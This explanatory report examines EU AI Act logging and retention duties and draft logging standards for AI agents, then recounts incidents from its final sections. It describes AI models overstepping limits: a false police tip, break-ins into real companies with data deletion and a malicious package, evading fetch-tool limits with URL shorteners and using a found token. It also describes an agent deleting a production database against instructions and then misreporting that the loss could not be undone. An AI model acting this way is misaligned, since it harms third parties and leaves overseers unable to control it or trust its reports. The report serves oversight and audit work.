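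Six months is short compared with the other periods in the Act. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can impose penalties for up to five years after an infringement. In 2032, an official could therefore read how an agent's log was supposed to work in 2028 but be unable to read the log, because the company had lawfully deleted it.

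The word "appropriate" could require keeping logs for longer than six months, but nobody has yet specified how long for any use. Suppose an employer's agent rejects an applicant in January, the employer deletes the log entries in July, and the applicant complains of discrimination in September. The employer kept the entries for the minimum period, but it is unclear whether six months was appropriate for recruitment. A simple Commission guideline could settle this, for example by tying the period to the time limit for discrimination claims.

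For systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents the Office needs for its work. An early order would stop the automatic deletion but can't restore entries already deleted.

### The conflict with data-protection law

An agent's log may contain CVs, addresses or medical details. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose. The AI Act does not affect the GDPR, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

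On the more plausible reading of this exception, the Act creates a legal duty to keep the log for six months, and the GDPR allows companies to process data that they need to meet a legal duty. The conflict between the two laws then begins after six months, when the company must justify keeping each kind of data for longer. On a broader reading, a company could decide after a month that it no longer needs the log, delete it and cite the GDPR, but the six-month minimum would then mean very little. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but the EU's institutions were still negotiating them in July 2026, according to White & Case.

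An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the law required a deletion or the company found it convenient. She needs a schedule that the company wrote before the deletions, giving the retention period for each kind of data and the reason for it.

Splitting the record reduces the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy. An employer could keep a log entry showing that the agent rejected application 4471, with the time and model version, for longer than it keeps the CV. This protects the applicant's privacy, but an investigator who can't read the CV can't check whether the agent judged it fairly.

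The Act's deletion and logging duties can conflict when police use a biometric system on recorded footage to search for a suspect. Police generally need authorization from a judge or a similar authority, though in urgent cases they can apply for it up to 48 hours later. If the authority refuses, they must delete the personal data linked to that use. But the system must log the input that led to a match, and the police must keep their logs for six months. The deletion duty probably prevails because it is more specific. The police file must still document that the search took place, so an auditor could count the refused searches and check that the images were deleted.

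### Access, monitoring and incident reports

A provider must give the authorities access to the logs under its control when they make a reasoned request. The article sets no deadline or format, so a provider that delivers an unreadable file after four months could plausibly argue that it complied. Compliance with the old US logging order was easier to test on this point because the FBI and CISA could set the deadline. The clause names only providers, but the authorities also have the general powers of product inspectors to demand documents, and the Act extends those powers to deployers.

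Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, they must analyze how a system interacts with other AI systems, which clearly applies to agents that pass tasks to one another. The amendment made the monitoring duty harder to audit. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding act by February 2026 listing what every plan must include, but now it only has to issue guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. Deployers must monitor the system based on the provider's instructions, so an auditor has little to test if the instructions omit what to look for.

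Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, a company that never reads its logs may start it very late. An auditor can find the first sign of trouble in the log and compare its date with that of the report. A long gap suggests poor monitoring but does not prove that the report was late.

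After an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule protects the system but doesn't mention the log. A drafter could improve it by adding that automatic log deletion stops on the day the incident is discovered.

The article on incidents is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that classify them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 as the dates for incident reporting too.

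### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for most breaches of the logging articles is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million. The higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited practices, such as certain uses of biometric surveillance.

For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure instead of the higher one. A startup with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000. Help Net Security's article wrongly says that the same formula applies to companies of every size. The amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

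A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The fine could apply to a company that filters unfavorable entries out of a log export.

The list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine includes the general duties of providers and deployers, which cover building logging and keeping logs. It does not name the article on access to logs or the one on incident reports. National authorities may therefore depend on their own country's law to fine a provider that withholds its log. The AI Office does not, because the amendment lets it impose fines up to the same maximum for a breach of any applicable provision.

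### When an agent is high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent falls under the logging articles if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses or if it is part of a regulated product in the way the Act describes, regardless of its capabilities. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, even if the agent can only write a score into a spreadsheet. An agent that pays invoices, deletes files or emails a client's documents may be able to do far more damage and still be outside the logging articles. Help Net Security's heading "Your agent is probably high-risk" is therefore a poor guide for most companies, although the examples under it, such as scoring credit applications, are listed uses.

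General assistants are harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organizations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because customers could use them for anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer depends on how the provider presents the product. If its manuals, contracts and advertising offer the system for general use and do not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. A provider whose advertisements show the agent sorting CVs cannot avoid this classification by forbidding recruitment use in its terms of service. An auditor can test this by comparing all of the provider's materials.

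Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the classification. Suppose one agent collects CVs, a second summarizes them and a third ranks the candidates. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat them as one system because together they influence a decision about a person. The handovers between the agents would then take place inside that system, so it would be hard to argue that a log without the handovers gives an appropriate level of traceability. A separate agent that only books interview rooms could probably stay outside the system.

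Human involvement does not by itself change the classification either. A provider can claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system, so an auditor can examine both the reasons and the registration. The exemption is never available for profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. An agent that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

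The exemption, the duties to document and register, and the exclusion of profiling are in the Act itself and are legally binding. The Commission's answers on general assistants, linked agents and human involvement come from draft guidelines, on which consultation closed on July 23, 2026. The guidelines would not bind anyone even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

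### Which company holds which log

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent that the vendor runs on its own servers. The agent uses a model hosted by a third company, sends emails through the employer's mail gateway, and passes some candidates to a background-check agent run by a fourth company.

| Record | Held by | Must the holder keep it under Articles 19 and 26(6)? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log | Vendor | Yes, as provider |
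| A copy of that log sent to the employer | Employer | Yes, as deployer |
| Requests to the model and its answers | Model company | Probably not, as it is neither provider nor deployer of the recruitment agent |
| List of delivered emails | Employer | Probably not, as the gateway generated it and the agent did not |
| The background-check agent's log | Fourth company | Unclear, even if the two agents count as one system |

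An auditor would most want the records in the third and fourth rows, because the vendor's harness did not write them. The articles require the companies to keep the record that needs checking, but not these other records, which an auditor could check it against.

They also leave "under their control" undefined. It might mean that a company stores the log or that it has a right to obtain it. If the vendor kept its log with a hosting service that deletes everything after 30 days, the vendor could say that its control ended on day 30. A guideline could prevent this by treating a log as under a company's control if the company can read it, export it, delete it or decide how long someone else keeps it. An auditor can check for these powers in the contract and the account settings.

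Contracts can fill some of the gaps. A provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act, and the amendment made breaches subject to the €15 million maximum fine. The agreement could require the model company to keep its records for a year and hand them over on request. However, the duty doesn't mention logs, and it exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, and many agent frameworks are open source.

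An employer can also become a provider unintentionally if it sets a general agent that is not high-risk to filter job applications. It then assumes all of the provider's duties, including building in logging. The original developer must normally supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would be responsible for logging that perhaps only the developer can change.

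### Who checks

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements. For seven of the eight listed areas, including recruitment, credit and education, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

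In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider that has fully applied harmonized standards may either assess itself or use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Since no harmonized standard on logging exists yet, a biometric provider would currently have to use a notified body. For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, which often involves a notified body. The Commission may limit the AI Act's logging duties for products whose own laws give equal protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify which.

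In an auditor's terms, the conformity assessment concerns design effectiveness. It takes place before any customer has used the system, so it can't show that logging worked throughout a year. It covers the requirement to build in logging but doesn't directly cover the duties to keep logs, and no one assesses the deployer in advance.

Evidence of how a system operates has to come from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise products already on sale. They can demand documentation and evaluate a system that may present a risk or that its provider may have wrongly classified as not high-risk. If they find a breach, they can order the company to correct it or withdraw the system. The Act gives them no fixed inspection cycle like the PCAOB's, so they may examine an agent's log only after somebody complains, when the relevant entries could be more than six months old.

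The AI Office replaces national authorities as the supervisor of some agents, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a model company sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise it and could appoint independent auditors to help. If a startup built the same agent on the same model, a national authority would supervise it.

### Whether the open wording is a strength

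Lawmakers can defend the open wording as proportionate, because the Act's high-risk uses range from scoring exams to controlling the water supply, and no single set of log fields would suit both. OMB withdrew its uniform list of logs for US agencies partly because it required too much data.

Open wording also lasts longer. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before companies widely used AI agents, but its phrase "events relevant for" identifying risks covers an agent's tool calls without amendment. The SEC had to keep reinterpreting its optical-disk rule as storage changed.

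These are good reasons not to list fields in the law. They don't explain why the Act doesn't specify whether anyone must be able to detect a missing or altered entry, who must leave logging switched on, or how soon an authority must receive the log. Those requirements depend little on the technology. The SEC's audit trail shows that a rule can give examiners a result to test without prescribing one kind of storage.

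The Act provides ways to add the details later. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 12 and on the duties of deployers, but the Act's list of articles for these guidelines omits Article 19, which covers how providers retain logs. Standards bodies are drafting logging standards. If they don't deliver them, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", and a provider that departs from those must justify that its solution is equally good. Following a harmonized standard is voluntary, but one would give auditors a common text. If no harmonized standard covers logging by December 2027, the most precise text an auditor can test against will often be one that the provider wrote about itself.

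## The draft European and international standards on AI logging

With a harmonized standard, providers don't have to work out for themselves what a broadly worded EU law requires. Suppose an authority doubts that a recruitment agent's log covers the events that Article 12 requires. Without a standard, the provider has to justify its choice of events. If the provider has followed a harmonized standard, the authority must presume that the system complies unless it can prove otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof.

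A standard gains this effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first requests the standard, and CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, draft it in a joint committee. National standards bodies then comment and vote in a stage called the enquiry. After publication, the Commission reviews the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex shows which clauses cover which requirements.

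The review takes time. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, listed the quality management standard as published in July 2026. The Commission announced the standard's citation at least eleven weeks later, on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

### Two drafts and their progress

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems generally. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to the AI Act and contains the annex needed for the presumption of conformity. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) attributes this division to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that standard's content a requirement.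 A provider that followed only ISO/IEC 24970 would probably not gain the presumption.

National bodies voted on the international draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. The enquiry on the European draft opened on May 28, 2026, more than 15 months late. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, gives July 27 as the close of voting. Neither standard was finished by late October, according to the European Parliament.

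CEN plans to publish the European standard on May 30, 2027. If the Commission's review takes at least eleven weeks again, providers can't rely on the standard before mid-August, less than four months before the logging duties begin for the listed uses.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets the two bodies publish an AI standard after a successful enquiry without the usual formal vote, and leave the enquiry comments for the next version. So an auditor could report an untestable clause during the enquiry and still see it published unchanged. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned of weaker consensus and serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

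Only the opening parts of the two drafts are free to read, and for the clauses in this table they include little more than the headings.

| Draft | Clauses that are not public |
|---|---|
| European, May 2026 | Most of the table of traceability levels (5.2.2); choosing and reassessing events (5.3); storage, retention and log protection (5.4); events to log (5.5); biometric systems (5.6); documentation (6); mapping to the Act (Annex ZA) |
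| International, November 2025 | Most of the clause on traceability (6.2); additional functions (6.3); monitoring of the logging component (6.4); triggers (7); information to log (8); storage and access (9); information model (Annex A) |

The final international draft may also differ from the November 2025 text. Anyone can buy the European draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body, lists it from €90.50. An audit firm can easily afford this, but the price might deter a rejected applicant who wants to know what the log of her case should contain.

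The committee's discussions are harder to follow. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, notes that confidentiality requirements cover all ongoing projects. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

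### What the European draft requires

Article 12 requires an appropriate level of traceability but does not define traceability. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, defines it as the ability to reconstruct, from the system's automatic logs, "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if the provider or an authority can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

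This definition, like the SEC's audit-trail rule, gives auditors a result to test. An auditor could pick a day three months ago, give the log to an engineer who had not worked on the agent, and ask which version was running that day and what it did. The log fails the test if the engineer can't answer.

However, an investigator may have other questions. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects an applicant because it misread her CV. The agent was the approved version and was doing the job it was sold for, so a log that doesn't show what it read could still satisfy the definition. The definition also relies entirely on the system's own logs and doesn't require anyone to compare them with an outside record.

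The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note extends this to an expected change that does not occur. If a recruiter is supposed to approve every rejection within a day and nobody does, the missing approval is an event. The addition is valuable because logs normally contain no trace of skipped steps. But software can record an absence only if a person has specified what should happen and by when. An auditor could ask for those specifications, then withhold an approval in a test to see whether a log entry appears.

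To decide how much traceability a system needs, the provider first identifies hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. It then answers a table of questions, each linked to additional requirements. The first question is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source.

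This could require much longer retention than the Act's six-month minimum. It also ties the retention period to how long harm may go unnoticed, which the US government's logging order did not do. In the earlier example, the applicant was rejected in January and complained of discrimination in September, after the employer had deleted the log. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so discrimination qualifies. The draft leaves the provider to decide whether the harm was irreversible, which is debatable because the job has gone to someone else but the employer could consider her for another.

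The provider also decides which hazardous situations to identify, and a situation it overlooks triggers no requirements. CEN's companion draft, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

The definition of harm is narrower in one respect than the Act's definition of a serious incident. It counts property damage only when the damage can lead to injury or to interference with fundamental rights. A provider that used only this definition to decide what to log might lack the records it needs to report an incident in which its system destroyed property.

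The draft covers changes to the list of events over time under the heading "Continual reassessment of events to log". Reassessment makes sense for agents because each new tool can bring new risks, but it also complicates an audit. If the provider stopped logging folder reads in June, an auditor who finds none in July's log needs to know about that decision to tell whether the log is faulty. The standard should therefore require a dated copy of every version of the list, with the reasons for each change. The public text does at least describe logs as recording events "according to pre-defined criteria", so a provider shouldn't invent its criteria after an incident.

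The draft follows Article 12 closely. It repeats the Act's three purposes for logging and adds the special requirements for remote biometric identification as a fourth. The clauses on events have separate headings for risks, substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. DIN's contents list includes a table matching the draft to the Act, but the table is not public, so it is unclear whether the presumption of conformity would extend to the provider's duty to keep logs. Deployers probably gain little from the draft, since it is mainly for providers.

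A definition can also weaken a duty that looks precise. The Act requires biometric systems to log the start and end of each use. The draft defines "operational use" as a continuous period when the system is active and identifying people. If a station's cameras ran without a break for a month, the log might show a single use, which would be little help to someone investigating what happened on one afternoon.

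### What the international draft adds

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes logging in more detail. It groups triggers, the events that prompt a log entry, into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. If an employer asked an agent to rank 200 CVs, the request and its outcome would come under operation, as would software errors, unusual inputs and possible attacks. Automated monitoring covers unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain and model drift, which is a change in how well the model performs as conditions change. An alarm that the agent was rejecting more women than men would belong in this group. A recruiter's decision to overrule a rejection would come under human oversight.

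The trigger for outcomes could be especially useful to investigators, because an agent can do harm without causing a software error. The clause on what to record seems to focus more on errors than on outcomes. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association that sells advice on AI, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft has separate headings for required and recommended information, but VDE's summary does not separate them.

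A log with these details would have revealed the gaps in SWE-agent's records, because a reply that the harness rejects is a failed operation. It might not help when an agent emails a CV to the wrong manager, because the software would not register a failure.

In the draft, the "logging component", which writes the log, can be inside the AI system or in a separate system. An auditor would generally prefer a separate system run by different people, but the public clauses don't require it. The draft also has a heading on monitoring this component for anomalies, which matters because a logger that has crashed can't record its own failure. As a partial substitute, the public text requires the provider's documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as when the log's memory is full. An auditor could fill the memory in a test and see whether the agent stops, overwrites old entries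 or continues without logging.

VDE reports that companies need long-term storage and secure backups only for logs they must keep for regulatory or legal reasons. A "governance scheme", a set of officially adopted rules, determines who can read, write or delete entries. An auditor can compare this scheme with the permissions in the live system, as in any test of access controls.

Outsiders may access the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when they are no longer needed. These conditions protect applicants' personal data. But VDE's summary mentions no deadline for handing over a log, so a reluctant company could spend months disputing whether an auditor's storage was secure enough.

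### What an outsider could test

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The table sorts the main public provisions by how useful they would be to an outsider.

| Group | Provision | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Testable as written | The system can record events automatically (European) | Run it and look for entries, though this proves only that some log exists |
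| Testable as written | Logs represent the logged events accurately (international) | Stage an action and compare it with its entry |
| Testable as written | Documentation justifies the criteria for logging events and specifies failure handling, "as applicable" (international) | Read it, then cause a failure |
| Depends on the provider's risk assessment | Logs last until irreversible harm can be identified (European) | Compare the retention period with the harms the provider identified |
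| Depends on the provider's risk assessment | The system logs relevant events (international) | Compare the log with the provider's criteria |
| Depends on the provider's risk assessment | The system can link related entries "if necessary to manage risk" (international) | Ask for the provider's reasons |
| Advice only | Entries have timestamps, in a standard format and in the order of events (international) | No breach to find |
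| Advice only | Someone checks that log data is accurate, complete and unaltered (international) | No breach to find |
| Advice only | The provider uses the example information model (international) | No breach to find |

Listing timestamps as advice is odd, since investigators can hardly reconstruct a sequence of events without them. VDE says logs must capture them, so the clause on required information may be stricter.

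A more serious gap is that the public clauses require accurate entries but list checking for missing ones only as something logging "can include". The European draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so its clause on log protection may cover missing entries, but that clause is not public.

Auditors can still use the provisions that depend on the provider's risk assessment by checking that the provider made the assessment before the period under examination and that the log matches it. But two companies selling almost identical recruitment agents could log different events and both conform. The presumption of conformity would then protect both choices, and an authority that considered one of the logs inadequate would have to prove it. The Commission could prevent this during its review by declining to cite the standard until the standard includes a minimum list of events.

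### Tool calls, delegation and model versions

Neither draft mentions tool calls in its public clauses. The closest provision is in the international draft, where the sources of information to log "can include" communication between the system and its components, and the system's use of stored or external data. A search of the employer's database would fit that description. Sending an email might count as an output. The draft requires systems to log events related to outputs, but the provider decides which of those events are relevant. A provider would find it hard to defend logging no tool calls, but an auditor couldn't point to a public clause that the provider had clearly broken.

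The international draft comes closer to covering delegation because it names "decision handoffs" between AI systems as a possible source of log data. It also requires documentation of interfaces with other systems, where applicable, so an auditor could find out which other agents a recruitment agent contacts. However, the public clauses don't require both agents to record a shared identifier, so an investigator might be unable to match their log entries.

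The draft also defines "transfer of control", which covers a change in the person or outside agent that supervises a system. The term would apply if a recruiter handed oversight of the agent to another program, but not if the agent only delegated a task.

Changes of model version have the best coverage. Under the European draft's definition of traceability, the log must help someone verify that the system matched the version placed on the market, which is difficult if the log doesn't identify the version that ran. A heading on potential substantial modifications may add further coverage. But it is unclear from the public text whether "version" includes a model hosted by another company. If that company replaced the model but kept the same general name, the provider could argue that its own product hadn't changed. Requiring the dated model version in every log entry would rule out that argument.

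### Why the drafts leave so much open

ISO/IEC's draft gives two main reasons for flexibility. The first is that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and this may change with users' needs, operating conditions or contact with other AI systems. A recruitment agent's provider might discover only after launch that the agent treats two-column CVs differently from others, and a logging list written beforehand would probably have left out CV layout.

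The draft also raises the question of whether AI systems could adapt their own logging, but leaves it open. That would be risky for an audit, because an agent that can stop recording certain events can hide them, whatever its reason for stopping. If a provider allows it, each adjustment should be treated as a program change that needs approval and is recorded in a log the agent can't edit.

The second reason is that logging makes a system more complex and can slow it down. Even a short delay may matter in a machine that must react within milliseconds, and a general standard has to suit such machines as well as office software. Storing logs is also expensive, as US agencies found when they tried to comply with the old logging order.

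*AI system logging*, an early proposal for a European standard, instead called for a defined log format with machine-readable schemas. These describe the permitted fields so that software can check the logs. BSI, the British standards body, invited comments on the proposal. Auditors who already examined AI systems and were consulted for it reported difficulty tracing machine-learning models and obtaining technical information in a usable form. Under the proposal, the format would have to allow additions, because it couldn't anticipate each system's actual risks. A shared format could also make audits cheaper for small companies, because software could do part of the work.

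The international committee kept much less of this idea. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a scope that included "requirements and guidance on a supporting information model". In the November 2025 draft, the model is an example in an annex that providers do not have to follow.

The early proposal has the better argument on format. Some fields are useful in any investigation of an agent: the time, the model version, the tool and its target, and an identifier for the task. An investigator can't recover a field that the agent never recorded, and she can ignore any she doesn't need. Uncertainty about future needs is still a reason to let providers add events.

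Cost is also a weaker objection to these fields than to full copies of everything an agent reads. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and each entry takes up one kilobyte, six months of entries would total about 1.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the log also kept a megabyte of content for each call, it would total about 1.8 terabytes and contain far more personal data. A standard could require these fields for every agent and let the risk assessment determine how much content to keep.

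## Deployed agents whose records were missing, wrong or read too late

A standard could require every agent to log the time, tool and target of each action, but that wouldn't ensure that anyone read the entries. In July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company testing the model had a log of the run but took 72 days to find the tip. In this case and in the break-ins described below, companies were testing the agents rather than selling their services, but the agents acted on other people's live systems.

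### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a tip on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site about open homicide cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

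Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. "Destructive", like "appropriate" in a logging rule, is too vague to test, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a vague false tip is destructive. Auditors could have tested a ban on submitting forms, and the harness could have enforced it.

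Anthropic and the police site both had a record of the tip. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that Anthropic's record was in its own test logs. The police site's record had empty name and contact fields, so the police had little chance of tracing the tip to Anthropic. The site had also marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, which spared them a false lead but meant that none of them would read it and ask where it came from.

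Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police looked for the submission and found it only after Anthropic told them. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, and reporting took the other nine. A deadline that starts at discovery, such as the EU AI Act's usual 15 days for serious incidents, would therefore have made no difference even if it had applied.

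Anthropic's own report gives October 8 as the date it shared the finding. The company reportedly notified the police on October 7 and met them the next day, so both dates may be right. A rule with a reporting deadline would have to define what counts as notice.

On July 23, five days after the tip, Anthropic began searching its logs for test runs in which its models might have broken into other companies' systems. A search for break-ins would not normally flag a polite message on a public form. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new automatic check that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5 had internet access because its task required it, so this check would probably have missed the tip too.

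Anthropic already kept logs, so a rule that required only that would have changed nothing. To shorten the 72 days, a rule would have had to require Anthropic to list every message an agent sends to an outside person or website and to review the list within, say, a week. It would also have had to specify what the reviewer looks for, such as false statements and messages to public authorities. An auditor could sample form submissions from the log and compare the date of each with the date of its review. The list would be long for an agent that visits thousands of pages, but software could sort it by recipient, making the few messages to police departments easier to find.

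The rule could also require that, within two weeks of sending a false message, the company tell the recipient it was false. The company would then gain no extra time by reading its logs late, as it would if the deadline started when it discovered the error.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the others show what a log can miss even when it contains every tool call. Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the fetch tool it uses to read web pages. A log of only the requested addresses would show the short link and not the site behind it. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Because the token was genuine, the agency's records may have shown those queries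 as ordinary dashboard traffic. A rule would have to require logs to include the final address of each request and the credential the agent used.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in a test, which is encouraging but limited evidence because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and argued that it underscored the need for independent verification.

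### Break-ins that the first search missed

The break-ins Anthropic was searching for had happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside company that helped with the tests, had given them access because of a "misunderstanding". Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

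Anthropic had transcripts of these runs, which logged the model's reasoning and tool calls, but did not start reviewing them until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Before the review, neither Anthropic nor the companies whose systems its models had entered had noticed the incidents. Members of Congress noted in a letter that Rep. Casar's office published that the earliest incident Anthropic had described to them, from April 2026, went undetected for about three months. They saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

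On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

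An auditor would recognize the mistake as sampling from an incomplete population. The list of transcripts to examine was incomplete, even if the transcripts were perfect. The gap came to light when the company had to assemble the records for an outsider. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases that the company's own account leaves out.

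Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A well-drafted rule could have made most of this reading unnecessary. If a run should have no internet access, any outgoing connection is a deviation, whatever the model did with it. The rule would have had to require that the network, not the harness, record every connection, and that someone compare this record daily with the list of runs allowed online. The January break-in should then have been discovered within a day or so. Because an outside company helped with the tests, the rule would also have had to specify who keeps the network record. An auditor could test these controls by opening a harmless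 connection from a run that should have none and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a service that writes and hosts software. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it deleted the live production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but he tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded.

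Lemkin noticed this failure quickly because the data was his own and he was working with the agent at the time. The agent had wrongly described the record that mattered, Replit's stored copy of the project. If a customer had believed the agent, they might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

Most of what outsiders know about the deletion comes from Lemkin's posts, which include screenshots of the conversation in which the agent admitted the deletion and said it had "panicked". Many news reports repeated this explanation, but it is not evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards, as it did the false statement about the backup. The database's record of the command and the instructions the agent had received before running it would be better evidence.

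Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. This is a better remedy than any log, because an agent without access to live data cannot delete it. For agents that do need access, a rule would have to require the database to record each command that changes or deletes live data and link that command to the permission given for it. The rule would also have to let customers see that record and the state of their backups without asking the agent. An auditor could test this by deleting a dummy table and asking a customer to find out what happened.

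Investigators could recover the main events in these cases, but some logs omit such events. In 2025, for example, Microsoft's office assistant left some file accesses out of its audit log.

### What an agent's own account is worth

Anthropic at first relied too much on its models' explanations of the break-ins. In July it reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this on Claude's visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

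Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single tool results from the run, without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The raw tool results were therefore a better guide to the situation than the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote about them during the run.

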